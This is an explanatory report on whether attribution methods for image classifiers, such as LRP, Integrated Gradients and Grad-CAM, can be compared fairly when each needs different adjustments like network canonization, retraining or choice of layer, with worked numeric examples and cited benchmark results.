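# Can explanation methods be compared fairly when each needs different adjustments to work well?

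## What is being compared, and what could "fair" mean?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that tries to make trained models' decisions understandable to people. For neural networks that classify images, its most familiar product is the heat map, an overlay whose bright areas mark the pixels that supposedly mattered. Attribution methods produce these maps by giving each input feature, such as a pixel, a score for its part in one output of a model.

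Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods, which often give different maps for the same photograph, so people who need one look to published comparisons for a ranking. But few methods work well without adjustment. One needs a second image to measure against, another gives poor maps until somebody rewrites the network, and a third gives maps so grainy that its users smooth them first. Which of these adjustments a comparison allows can determine which method ranks first.

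### One network, nine methods

VGG16 is a widely used image classifier. It takes a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and computes a score for each of 1,000 classes. A final softmax step turns these scores into probabilities. In *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, Alber (2019) explains this network with many methods under one scheme. He picks the highest class score and treats the network as a function f that turns an image x into that score. Each method takes f and x and returns a map of the same size as x.

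- The gradient, also known as a saliency map, is the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel value. It shows how sharply the class score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel.
- Input times gradient multiplies each entry of the gradient map by the pixel's own value. A pixel with value zero gets no credit, however sensitive the class score is to it.
- Integrated Gradients needs a reference input as well, for instance a black image. It averages the gradient over a series of images between the reference and the photograph, multiplies the average by the difference between the two, and returns one number per pixel.
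- SmoothGrad adds random noise to the photograph many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and returns the average.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and passes it backwards through the network, by a rule chosen for each layer, until every pixel holds a share.
- Grad-CAM works at an inner layer, normally the last convolutional one, where VGG16 has condensed the photograph to a grid of 14 by 14 cells. It weights that layer's activation maps by their average gradients, adds them up, drops negative values and returns a coarse map, which software then enlarges to the size of the photograph.
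- Occlusion covers one patch of the photograph at a time and records how far the class score falls.
- LIME cuts the photograph into segments, greys out random selections of them and fits a simple linear model to the class scores that result. The coefficients of the linear model become the scores of the segments.
- SHAP rests on the Shapley value from cooperative game theory: a segment's score is the average change in the output when that segment joins the others in random order. Exact calculation is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, according to Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, so practical versions work from samples.

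The methods need different kinds of access to the network, though their maps may look alike. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP only need to run it. The gradient methods need its derivatives, and LRP needs its internal structure, layer by layer. The methods also require different amounts of computation. In Alber's implementations, Integrated Gradients takes 32 evaluations of the network for one photograph and LIME takes 1,000. The numbers in the maps don't have a common unit either. A gradient is a rate of change per unit of pixel value, while Integrated Gradients returns shares of a difference between two class scores. LIME scores segments, and Sarpong and Commey warn that scores for pixels and scores for segments are not directly comparable unless the study states how it grouped the pixels.

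### Why there is usually no correct answer

It is hard to rank the nine methods by checking each map against the correct one. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues describe the obstacle as a paradox: judging an explanation requires precise knowledge of how the model behaves, but people want explanations because they lack that knowledge.

Human judgement cannot establish whether an explanation is correct. A person who sees a basketball in a photograph expects the map to highlight the ball, but the network may have learned to recognise the court and the players, as Alber suspects of VGG16. If so, a map that highlights the court is correct even though it looks wrong to that person.

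A deeper difficulty is that there is also no agreed rule for dividing credit among inputs that act together, and more knowledge of the network would not supply one. The weights of VGG16 are public, and anyone can record every multiplication it performs on a photograph, but this doesn't settle how to divide the credit among the 150,528 input numbers. Sarpong and Commey argue that when two attribution methods differ, asking which is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers, where axioms are the formal properties one might demand of such a method.

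Some researchers design tests in which part of the correct answer is known. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, place several images in a grid and disconnect them inside the network, so that only one image can influence a given class score. Any credit assigned to the other images must therefore be an error. The test does not determine how credit should be divided within the connected image.

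For ordinary networks, researchers fall back on scoring tests, procedures that turn explanations into a number so that methods can be ranked. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, sort them into five families:

- Faithfulness tests measure how well an explanation reflects what the model actually used, often by overwriting the highest-scoring pixels first and recording how fast the class score falls.
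- Localization tests measure the share of an explanation's scores that falls inside the region where people expect the evidence to be, such as a box around the dog.
- Robustness tests measure how much an explanation changes when the photograph changes very slightly.
- Complexity tests measure how far the scores concentrate on a few pixels, and usually reward concentration.
- Randomization tests measure how much an explanation changes after somebody scrambles parts of the model, or asks for the map of a different class.

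A faithfulness test of this sort replaces the pixels it removes with another value, called the replacement value. Many papers use "baseline" for both the replacement value, which is part of the test, and the reference input, which is part of the explanation method.

The five families can give conflicting results. Imagine a sham method that returns the same small bright spot in the middle of every photograph without using the network. Its maps never change, so its robustness is perfect. The spot is compact, so it scores well on complexity. It would also do respectably on localization, because photographers tend to centre their subjects, a bias that Pahde and colleagues point out in the standard object-recognition dataset they use. A randomization test would expose the sham, but a researcher who used only a robustness test would rank it first.

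### What counts as an adjustment

Users of most machine learning tools normally pick the settings that give the best predictions. Explanation methods also have settings but, as Alber observes, no clear criterion for choosing them. Researchers change more than settings, so "adjustment" here means anything that somebody chooses or changes to make a method work well.

| Kind of adjustment | What changes | Example |
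|---|---|---|
| Settings of the method | A choice inside the procedure | The amount of noise that SmoothGrad adds |
| Changes to the network | The model on which the method runs | Canonization for LRP: merging a normalization layer into its neighbour, with no change in what the network computes |
| Processing of the output | The finished map | Taking absolute values, or merging three colour channels into one |

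A configuration is a method together with one complete set of adjustments. Published rankings list methods, but experiments always compare configurations, and a single method can have many. For one rule of LRP on one network, Pahde and colleagues try six values of one parameter in each of four groups of layers, with and without canonization, for a total of 2,592 configurations.

Rewriting a network without changing the function it computes affects some explanation methods but not others. The plain gradient is unaffected because it depends only on that function. This property is called implementation invariance. Pahde and colleagues say that LRP lacks it, but Sarpong and Commey say that LRP's standard rules have it on certain architectures.

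Processing a method's output often changes its content, though it can look like mere presentation. For example, a map with signs separates evidence for "dog" from evidence against it, and taking absolute values erases that distinction. Studies with human judges cannot avoid processing altogether. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes a survey on three methods whose maps came in such different graphical formats that they confused pilot participants. A student redrew all the maps in one style before the survey began. This was sensible, but it meant that the survey participants judged the redrawn maps, not the originals.

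Some adjustments change what is being explained. Alber removes the softmax before applying any method. Cai and colleagues prove that a feature can raise the class score for "dog" but lower the probability of "dog", because it raises the scores of rival classes by more. Such a feature should get positive credit if the softmax is removed and negative credit if it is kept. Two teams that differ only on this step could therefore report maps with opposite signs, and both maps could be correct.

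### Three meanings of "fair"

A fair comparison could mean testing all methods under identical conditions, giving each method an equal opportunity to do well, or using every method to answer the same question.

A laboratory scientist would first ask for identical conditions. Every method runs on the same network and photographs, with the same reference input and output processing, so that any remaining difference must come from the method. Rao and colleagues likewise argue for comparing methods on an "equal footing". Grad-CAM usually explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, while gradient methods trace the class score all the way back to the pixels, so Rao and colleagues apply every method at the same layers. Sarpong and Commey state the general principle that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods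 share a reference, a path from reference to input, a way of perturbing the input and a definition of an absent feature.

This principle is hard to apply because it is unclear where the conditions end and the method begins. In Sarpong and Commey's own framework, an attribution method consists largely of choices that could count as conditions. For example, Integrated Gradients follows a straight line between the reference and the photograph. If that line is replaced with a series of progressively less blurred copies of the photograph, the result is known by a different name, Blur Integrated Gradients. If the path counts as a condition, the two methods cannot be compared, because they use different paths. Any rule of identical conditions therefore needs a list of what must be identical and a justification for that list.

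Equal opportunity, where each method receives a comparable effort at adjustment, is closer to what engineers want, because they will tune whichever method wins before using it. LRP gets its canonized network and SmoothGrad gets a suitable amount of noise. Cai and colleagues note that the best method and its best settings vary with the type of input, the architecture and the number of features, so a common setting will suit some methods by luck. But without correct answers to compare against, we can only judge how well a method does by the scoring tests. If a method is tuned on a test and then ranked by the same test, its rank partly reflects the tuning. Tuning also has more chances to improve LRP, which has thousands of configurations, than the plain gradient, which has hardly any settings.

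Fairness can also mean requiring that all methods be used to answer the same question. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) treats agreement between methods as a sign of a robust explanation only where the methods share a goal. On this view, it would make no sense to compare a SHAP explanation of a model's overall functioning with a LIME explanation of one decision. The same applies to ranking, since a higher score doesn't show that one method is better than another if their goals differ. This requirement is also a better reason than tidiness to compare methods at the same layer, because explaining the last stage of a network and explaining all of it are different tasks. Unlike a requirement of identical conditions, it allows two methods to run under different conditions as long as the difference doesn't change the question.

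These meanings often coincide, but they differ even in a simple comparison, such as the plain gradient against Integrated Gradients on one photograph of a dog, x. Integrated Gradients requires a reference input, x′. Its formula multiplies the difference x − x′ by an average of gradients taken between the two images, so it can't be computed without x′. The formula for the plain gradient contains only x.

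Identical conditions would mean giving both methods a black reference image, which the gradient can't use, or giving neither one, in which case Integrated Gradients can't run. Equal opportunity would let the researcher search for the reference image with which Integrated Gradients scores best, but the gradient has no equivalent setting to search. The two methods also don't answer the same question. Integrated Gradients divides up the difference in class score between the dog photograph and a black image, while the gradient describes how a tiny change to the photograph would affect the score. A researcher could bring the two closer by multiplying the gradient by x − x′. With a reference of all zeros, though, the product is input times gradient, which is a different method, so the researcher would have made the comparison consistent by replacing one of the methods being compared.

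### Fixing the terms in advance

Which meaning of "fair" to use depends on what the explanation is for. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) argues that evaluation results tend not to carry over beyond the setting that produced them, and that the importance of each criterion may vary by area of application. Stefanowski adds that how useful an explanation is depends strongly on the recipient's knowledge, preferences and task.

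One response is to fix the question, the model, the reference, the permitted adjustments and the scoring test in writing for each application before comparing methods. In this report, an "interpretation context" means this written specification, though the phrase is not an established technical term.

The closest published proposal to an interpretation context is a ten-item reporting checklist by Sarpong and Commey. It covers many of the same details, including the model and the exact output being explained, the unit that counts as a feature, the reference, the meaning of "absent", and the results of at least one faithfulness or similar test. The checklist is meant to disclose these details so that others can reproduce and interpret an attribution, while an interpretation context would also restrict the choices. Researchers could satisfy all ten items even if they had searched for a good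 reference for their own method and left the rival methods on a default.

Suppose a team wants to know whether VGG16 recognises a retriever by the animal or by the lawn it stands on. It might set the following terms in its interpretation context. The question is which regions raise the "retriever" score above its value for a blurred copy of the same photograph, which serves as the reference. The model is the deployed network with the softmax removed. Any method may run on a rewritten network if the class scores stay the same, and the team may choose settings only on photographs kept out of the final test. All maps keep their signs, and a single faithfulness test with a stated replacement value scores them. These terms exclude the plain gradient from the comparison because it cannot use the blurred copy as a reference. A team that wanted to know which pixels an attacker could change very slightly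 to the greatest effect would write a different context, in which the plain gradient would be an obvious candidate.

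## Is it fair to rewrite the network for one method and not for another?

The team in the retriever example let any method run on a rewritten network, as long as the class scores stayed the same. Gradient methods gain nothing from such rewriting. It mostly matters for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and its relatives, because their maps depend on how a network arranges its computation. Merging two layers can improve or spoil these maps even when the output stays the same.

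### How LRP passes a score backwards

As LRP passes the class score backwards, each neuron's share, or relevance, goes to the neurons that feed it, and the total should stay constant down to the pixels. This property is known as conservation. One common way to divide the relevance is the γ-rule:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [ aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) / Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺) ] · Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the activation of neuron j in the lower layer, and wⱼₖ is the weight connecting it to neuron k in the layer above. The term wⱼₖ⁺ equals that weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. The fraction is neuron j's share of everything that flows into k, and the setting γ makes positive weights count more.

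Suppose a neuron receives +3 from one input and −1 from another, so its output is 2, and it has a relevance of 2 to pass back to them. With γ = 0, the inputs get 3 and −1. With γ = 1, the positive contribution doubles to 6 while the negative one stays at −1, so the inputs get 2.4 and −0.4. As γ grows without limit, they approach 2 and 0, so the negative evidence gradually disappears while the total stays at 2.

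Pahde and colleagues point out that two older LRP rules are extreme cases of this rule. At γ = 0 it becomes the ε-rule, which treats positive and negative contributions equally (ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero). As γ → ∞ it becomes the α1β0-rule, which ignores negative contributions. Users raise γ to make the maps less noisy. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, describe the drawback as a bias towards positive contributions.

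### Two networks that compute the same function

Network A computes y = x₁ and ignores its second input, x₂. Network B has a middle layer with h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₂, and it outputs y = h₁ − h₂. The x₂ terms cancel, so both networks compute the same function. For the input (1, 1), both output 1.

In network A, all the relevance goes to x₁, so the explanation is (1, 0). In network B, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, but h₂ enters the output with a minus sign, so a rule that follows only positive contributions gives all the relevance to h₁. Since x₁ and x₂ contribute equally to h₁, each gets half of it, and the explanation is (0.5, 0.5), even though x₂ cannot affect the output. Input times gradient gives (1, 0) for both networks, because the derivative of y with respect to x₂ is zero in A and 1 − 1 = 0 in B.

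So LRP with this rule is not implementation invariant. The size of the failure depends on γ, because the relevance of x₂ in network B is γ/(1 + 2γ), which is zero at γ = 0, one sixth at γ = 0.25 and close to one half when γ is very large. In this example, the setting that cleans up LRP's maps also makes them depend on how the network is built. Nonlinear layers can break implementation invariance too. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, credit the first counterexample to Sundararajan and colleagues, who in 2017 compared two equivalent networks that differed only in the arrangement of their ReLUs, the units that turn negative values into zero.

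### Merging a normalization layer

Batch normalization, a type of layer that makes training more stable, often causes this problem in image classifiers. During training, it rescales its inputs using the mean and spread of the current batch of images. After training, it uses fixed values, which makes it a linear step that can merge with a neighbouring layer.

Suppose a linear layer computes wx + b, and a batch-normalization layer with mean μ, standard deviation σ, scale s and shift t follows it. Together they compute

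s · (wx + b − μ)/σ + t = (sw/σ) · x + [ s(b − μ)/σ + t ]

The right-hand side is a single linear layer with weight sw/σ and bias s(b − μ)/σ + t. Real software also adds a tiny constant to the variance. With weight w = 2, bias b = 1, mean μ = 3, standard deviation σ = 2, scale s = 4 and shift t = −1, the new weight is 4 · 2/2 = 4 and the new bias is 4 · (1 − 3)/2 − 1 = −5, so the fused layer computes 4x − 5. At x = 2, the original linear layer gives 5, which batch normalization turns into 4 · (5 − 3)/2 − 1 = 3. The fused layer also gives 8 − 5 = 3.

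The output is the same, but LRP's result can differ, for example under a rule that follows only positive contributions and treats each bias as one more input. In the fused layer, the output of 3 is the sum of 8 from x and −5 from the bias, so x gets all 3 units of relevance. In the original pair, the normalization layer's offset is negative, so the linear layer's output first gets all 3 units. That output is the sum of 4 from x and 1 from the bias, so x gets four fifths of the 3 units, or 2.4.

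Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues derived such fusions for LRP in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), when some researchers were skipping the normalization layers in the backward pass. They judged the results by eye on two small image datasets, preferring maps with a bright object outline and a blank background. By that standard, fusion helped convolutional networks, but the maps for fully connected networks with batch normalization were unusable with or without fusion. The standard is weak because it rewards a map for matching what a person would highlight.

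Pahde and colleagues also use the term "canonization" for more complicated cases. DenseNet, an architecture in which each block feeds all later ones, has a ReLU between batch normalization and the next convolution, so the two can't be merged directly. Pahde and colleagues first swap the normalization and the ReLU, replacing the ReLU with a unit whose threshold depends on the normalization layer's parameters. They then merge the normalization and the convolution.

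### What canonization did to the scores

Pahde and colleagues then measured whether canonization improves explanations. They used four pretrained classifiers (VGG-16, ResNet-18, EfficientNet-B0 and DenseNet-121) and up to 640 photographs from each of 50 randomly chosen classes in ILSVRC2017, a standard object-recognition dataset. On each network, in its original and its canonized form, they ran three methods or configurations:

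- Excitation Backprop, a separate method that is equivalent to the α1β0-rule.
- LRP-ε+, which uses the α1β0-rule in convolutional layers and the ε-rule in fully connected ones.
- LRP-α2β1, which also uses the ε-rule in fully connected layers. In convolutional layers it counts the positive contributions twice and subtracts the negative ones once.

For faithfulness, they blurred image regions in order of relevance and averaged the fall in the class score, so higher is better.

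| Network | Excitation Backprop, before → after | LRP-α2β1, before → after | LRP-ε+, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.36 → 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.30 → 0.30 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.28 → 0.30 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.26 → 0.33 |

Canonization has little effect on faithfulness on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. On EfficientNet-B0, however, LRP-α2β1 is the best of the three before canonization and the worst after it. Its initial lead over LRP-ε+ was only 0.01, which could easily be chance, but its score then fell by 0.09. The same happens on a second dataset, Pascal VOC, for which Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned the networks. There LRP-α2β1 falls from 0.18, the highest of the three, to 0.11, the lowest.

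On DenseNet-121, Excitation Backprop's faithfulness doubles, from far behind the other two to almost level with them.

The other tests show similar swings. On EfficientNet-B0, Excitation Backprop and LRP-α2β1 both scored 0.79 for localization before canonization, and LRP-ε+ scored 0.69. Afterwards, LRP-ε+ scored 0.79 and the other two scored 0.72 and 0.73. A second localization test measures how much of the expected region the highest-ranked pixels cover. Pahde and colleagues also ran this test on a Relation Network, which answers questions about computer-generated scenes, using masks that mark the objects needed for each answer. On complex questions, Excitation Backprop scored 0.66 and a custom LRP configuration scored 0.54 before canonization. Afterwards, they scored 0.62 and 0.63 respectively.

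Some scores got worse even where the maps arguably improved. Canonized networks often did worse on the randomization test, which gives better scores to maps that differ between classes. Pahde and colleagues think the maps for different classes became more alike because they now concentrate on the object, and they advise caution with the test. The original DenseNet-121 had slightly sparser maps than the canonized one, but its maps concentrated on small groups of pixels that, judging by the faithfulness scores, did not reflect what the network used.

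Pahde and colleagues conclude that α2β1 seems to be a poor choice for EfficientNets. They may be right, but they infer this from the canonized network's scores. Someone who had tested only the original network would have recommended α2β1 based on the same measure.

Canonization also affects which LRP settings work best. The search over 2,592 configurations used VGG-13, a smaller version of VGG-16, and a different configuration scored best on each test. Robustness scores depended mainly on γ in the earliest layers, while randomization scores depended mainly on γ in the final classification layers. Canonization changed which γ in the early layers gave the most faithful maps, so a value tuned on the original network may be wrong for the rewritten one.

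### Is it enough that the function stays the same?

The argument for canonization is that it doesn't change the function the network computes. Networks A and B are therefore equally suitable for studying which pixels affect the retriever score, and nothing is lost by choosing the one on which LRP works better. Canonization also doesn't disadvantage the other methods. Gradient methods produce the same maps on both networks, which is why Pahde and colleagues left them out of the experiment, and LIME and SHAP use only the network's outputs, which are also the same. A researcher can therefore run every method on the canonized network and meet even a strict requirement for identical conditions.

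Canonization helps only some methods, though, so it can decide a ranking. If Integrated Gradients scored 0.20 for faithfulness on DenseNet-121 (an invented figure), it would beat Excitation Backprop on the original network and lose to it on the canonized one, even though its own maps would be the same on both. This seems acceptable to me only from a user's point of view. Anyone free to merge the layers would do so before running Excitation Backprop, so a ranking made without merging would not apply to them.

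The more serious objection is that the explanation then depends on which form of the network the user chose. Merging a large classifier's normalization layers removes only one source of variation. Two teams whose equivalent networks differ in some other way, as A and B do, would still get different maps after canonizing both. Canonization therefore doesn't give every function one correct form, as the word suggests, even if it is easy to prefer A to B. Pahde and colleagues also mention the possibility of canonizing only parts of a network, which would add many more forms to choose from.

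A researcher could also decide whether to rewrite a network by checking which form scores better. Pahde and colleagues describe canonization as an extra option for adapting a method to a task. If a researcher canonizes DenseNet-121 because the scores rise, but leaves EfficientNet-B0 alone because the score of LRP-α2β1 falls, the comparison should count the form of the network as a tuned setting. A rewrite is easier to defend if the researcher adopts it in advance for a stated reason, such as the lack of an LRP rule for batch normalization.

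The defence also assumes that the goal is to explain the function the network computes. An engineer deciding which neurons to remove from a network needs an explanation of the original network, because a fused version no longer contains all its parts.

### Retraining the last layer

Retraining even one layer changes the model itself. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) started from image networks trained with labels, without labels (MoCov2, BYOL and DINO), or on pairs of images and text (CLIP). They froze these networks and trained only a new final classification layer, which held less than 10% of the parameters. They trained one version of this layer with cross-entropy and another with binary cross-entropy. Cross-entropy, the usual objective, compares the classes with one another through the softmax, while binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no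 decision.

They then placed images of different classes in a grid and measured what share of the positive credit for a class fell on the correct image. For LRP on a conventional ResNet-50, the change of objective had large effects:

| Training of the frozen network | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52% | 92% |
| MoCov2 | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |

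Gairola and colleagues suspect that the cause is the softmax, which depends only on the differences between class scores. Scores of 5 and 3 give the same probabilities as scores of 105 and 103. Adding the same weights to every class in the final layer therefore changes no probability, and the cross-entropy loss stays the same. But LRP starts from the class score, so the added weights affect its map. Gairola and colleagues constructed two final layers that always give the same probabilities, and LRP's localization score was 65.7% with one and 11.9% with the other. Binary cross-entropy penalizes raising the scores of all classes, because doing so makes the predictions for the wrong classes worse.

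These two layers resemble networks A and B, except that A and B have the same output, while the two layers have different class scores and agree only after the softmax. The gradient of the class score would also differ between them, so implementation invariance offers no protection here. Whether two networks "compute the same function" depends on which output is compared. The retriever team required the class scores to stay the same, which rules out swapping one of these layers for the other. If it had required only the same probabilities, the swap would have been allowed, even though it changes LRP's score by more than 50 points.

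Retraining with binary cross-entropy changes the network's predictions. On vision transformers, accuracy rose from 77.2% to 77.6% with DINO and fell from 76.3% to 75.1% with MoCov3. Some explanation methods also benefit more than others. On a transformer trained with labels, the localization score rose by 15.7 points for CGW1, which propagates explanations through the attention layers, but by only 0.4 points for Attention Rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers. On conventional ResNet-50 networks, input times gradient and Grad-CAM showed no consistent gain.

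A team that is still building its classifier can reasonably choose the model that is easier to explain, check that its accuracy is still good enough, and run all the methods on it. Gairola and colleagues found changes that improved both accuracy and explanations. When they replaced the single final layer on DINO with three B-cos layers, whose design encourages the weights to align with the input, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.1% and the localization score of Integrated Gradients rose from 70% to 89%. Ordinary layers in the same place lowered the localization score on ImageNet. But if the classifier is already in use, a map from a retrained version explains a different model. Retraining for LRP and testing Grad-CAM on the original would be worse still, because the scores would mix differences between methods with differences between models. Nishankar and colleagues avoid the problem by explaining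 publicly released networks exactly as practitioners deploy them.

### New rules for transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models and many image classifiers, are harder to canonize. They usually use layer normalization, which computes a new mean and spread for every input, so it can't be merged into a fixed linear layer. They also use attention, in which the network compares a "query" for each token (a piece of text or a patch of an image) with the "keys" of other tokens, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and uses these weights to average the tokens' "values". This multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, which LRP's standard rules don't handle well. Researchers have therefore mostly changed the rules rather than the network.

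Ali and colleagues proposed one solution in 2022, now known as CP-LRP. It treats the attention weights as constants, so that relevance flows only through the values. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, send relevance through the attention weights as well. When the network multiplies two quantities, AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each. For the softmax it uses

Rᵢ = xᵢ(Rᵢ′ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ′)

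where xᵢ is an input of the softmax, sᵢ is the corresponding output and R′ is the relevance that arrives from above. With inputs 2 and 0, the outputs are about 0.88 and 0.12. If one unit of relevance arrives at the first output, the first input gets 2 · (1 − 0.88), or about 0.24, and the second gets nothing. The remaining 0.76 goes to a bias term. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by pointing out that a softmax gives non-zero outputs even when all its inputs are zero, so the inputs should not get all the credit. In their own tests on language models such as LLaMa 2 and on vision transformers, AttnLRP was more faithful than the alternatives. They use the γ-rule only for vision transformers, where they saw noisy maps, and the ε-rule for language models.

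The new rules do not restore implementation invariance. You et al. show this with the product x₁x₂x₃, which is 24 at (2, 3, 4). If the network multiplies the first two numbers first, equal splitting gives relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, equal splitting gives 12, 6 and 6. They also built two small digit classifiers with simplified attention that had no softmax. The classifiers shared all their weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. AttnLRP's maps for the two had a correlation of 0.79, while those of Integrated Gradients matched perfectly.

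However, invariance did not make Integrated Gradients accurate. You et al. compared each map with leave-one-out scores, which record how much the output changes when one feature is removed. Integrated Gradients had a correlation of −0.37 with these scores, and AttnLRP's was close to zero on both networks. On film reviews classified by the language model BERT, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out more closely than AttnLRP did on one dataset (0.52 against 0.22) and about as closely on another (0.26 against 0.25). You et al. suggest canonizing whole attention blocks, by analogy with merging batch normalization, but have not built such a method.

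Later versions of LRP differ in what they add. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) presents positional attribution as what LRP for transformers was missing. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which works through the graph of elementary operations that the software records when the network runs. Researchers should then not have to derive a rule for every new type of layer, but the graph still depends on how someone coded the network. Even methods with the same name can follow different procedures. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations of LRP for transformers applied its rules only inside the attention blocks.

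HiLRP, the method of Nishankar and colleagues, extends LRP to vision transformers that reduce the image's resolution in stages. It sorts their operations into four types and has one rule for each. On several such networks, a straightforward extension of AttnLRP produced relevance that vanished or grew several times over, yet its maps still did well on localization tests. Nishankar and colleagues chose CP-LRP's treatment of attention because it kept 82% of the relevance in their tests, compared with 29% for AttnLRP's softmax rule, although the softmax rule localized better on a standard vision transformer. They report that, of the methods they tested, only HiLRP remained valid on every family of transformers. However, one of their main criteria was conservation of relevance, which HiLRP's rules are designed to guarantee and most of the other methods are not.

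HiLRP also shows how little separates changing a rule from rewriting a network. Its software replaces the normalization, attention and linear layers with versions that give the same output but have different derivatives, then computes input times gradient. A comparison that banned rewritten networks but allowed new rules would accept HiLRP, even though its software modifies almost every layer. Nishankar and colleagues say they tuned only γ, which they set to 0.25, but they use 0.05 for the convolutional layers of one family of networks.

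## Are the methods explaining the same part of the network?

Grad-CAM usually explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer. In ResNet-152, a classifier with 152 layers of weights, that part is a single layer, whereas Integrated Gradients explains the whole network. Rao, Böhle and Schiele argued in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) that this difference gives Grad-CAM a much easier problem and skews any direct comparison.

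### Running any method at any layer

To remove the difference, Rao and colleagues split the network f into two parts:

f(x) = g(h(x))

The first part of the network, h, turns the photograph into activations at some layer, and the second part, g, turns those activations into the class score. Every method treats the activations as its input and explains only g. Grad-CAM is normally used with all the convolutional layers in h. For gradient methods, h normally does nothing, so g is the whole network. Moving the split lets either kind of method run at any layer.

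Moving a method to a deeper layer requires new adjustments. Integrated Gradients needs a reference set of activations there instead of a reference image. Occlusion covers patches 16 pixels wide at the input but 5 cells wide at deeper layers, where the maps are smaller. Rao and colleagues also enlarge the deeper maps to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between cells with weighted averages.

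The 2022 study used VGG11 and ResNet-18. The extended study covers seven convolutional networks and reports mainly on VGG19 and ResNet-152. In both, Rao and colleagues took photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence and arranged them in two-by-two grids of four different classes. They used every method to explain each class in turn, so 500 grids gave 2,000 maps per method. As in the grids of Gairola and colleagues, the localization score is the share of the positive credit for a class that falls on the correct image. A perfect map scores 1, a uniform map scores 0.25, and a map with no positive credit scores 0.

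### Scores at equal depth

At the input, the gradient methods placed positive credit almost as often outside the correct image as inside it. Grad-CAM did even worse. On VGG19 its median score was below 0.25, and its maps showed the edges in all four images, whatever the class. At the final convolutional layer, Integrated Gradients and input times gradient came close to Grad-CAM. On all seven networks, the two gradient methods improved steadily with depth, while Grad-CAM stayed poor until near the end. People usually run Grad-CAM at the final layer and Integrated Gradients at the input, so the difference between their results reflects the choice of layer more than the choice of method, at least on this test.

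On some networks, the agreement follows from simple algebra. Suppose the last convolutional layer has two activation maps, each with a left and a right cell. The first map holds 6 and 2, and the second holds 1 and 3. A ResNet averages each map and then applies one linear layer, here with weights of 1 for the first average and −1 for the second. The class score is 4 − 2 = 2, and its gradient is 0.5 in both cells of the first map and −0.5 in both cells of the second.

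- Input times gradient gives the left cell 6 · 0.5 − 1 · 0.5 = 2.5 and the right cell 2 · 0.5 − 3 · 0.5 = −0.5.
- Integrated Gradients with an all-zero reference gives the same numbers, because the gradient never changes between the reference and the input.
- Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the cells, which has no effect here, so it also gets 2.5 and −0.5. It then replaces the −0.5 with zero.

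The localization score ignores negative credit, so the three methods score the same, apart from small effects of enlarging the maps. Their agreement on a ResNet shows only that they are nearly the same method at that layer. VGG19 is more informative because it has three fully connected layers after the last convolution, so the methods' formulas differ. The methods still scored similarly there.

Equal depth doesn't help every method. In the example, the plain gradient is the same in the left and right cells, so its map is uniform and scores 0.25. Rao and colleagues found such constant scores for the gradient on all their networks except the two VGGs.

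### Credit for a picture that had no influence

A method may score low on these grids because of how the network works, even if its map is right. If two of the four images show dogs of different breeds, features of one dog can raise the class score of the other, and a map that highlights both may be right. Rao and colleagues therefore added the test with disconnected images, which they call DiFull. They pass each image through the convolutional layers separately and give each its own classification head. They also put images of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners to catch methods that highlight everything that looks like the class.

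Grad-CAM at the final layer fails this test. Suppose an activation map has two cells, one for each of two dogs, and both hold 6. The class score depends only on the left cell, with a weight of 1. The gradient is then 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so input times gradient correctly gives 6 and 0. Grad-CAM averages the gradient to 0.5 before multiplying, which gives 3 and 3. It therefore gives half the credit to the dog on the right, which could not have affected the score. Layer-CAM, a variant that weights each cell by its own gradient, avoids this error.

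How much this counts against Grad-CAM depends on the network. In an ordinary ResNet, the gradient is equal in every cell of the last layer, so averaging it loses nothing. The error occurs only when the classification head treats positions differently, as the fully connected layers of a VGG do. Rao and colleagues see a practical risk for models that learn to rely on one fixed region of the image. They also found similar results with DiPart, a milder version of the test in which neighbouring images can still influence the score near their borders.

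The gradient methods score almost perfectly on DiFull at every layer, even at the input, where they did badly on the ordinary grids. They are noisy, but they assign no attribution to a region with no influence, because the gradient there is zero.

### LRP at every layer

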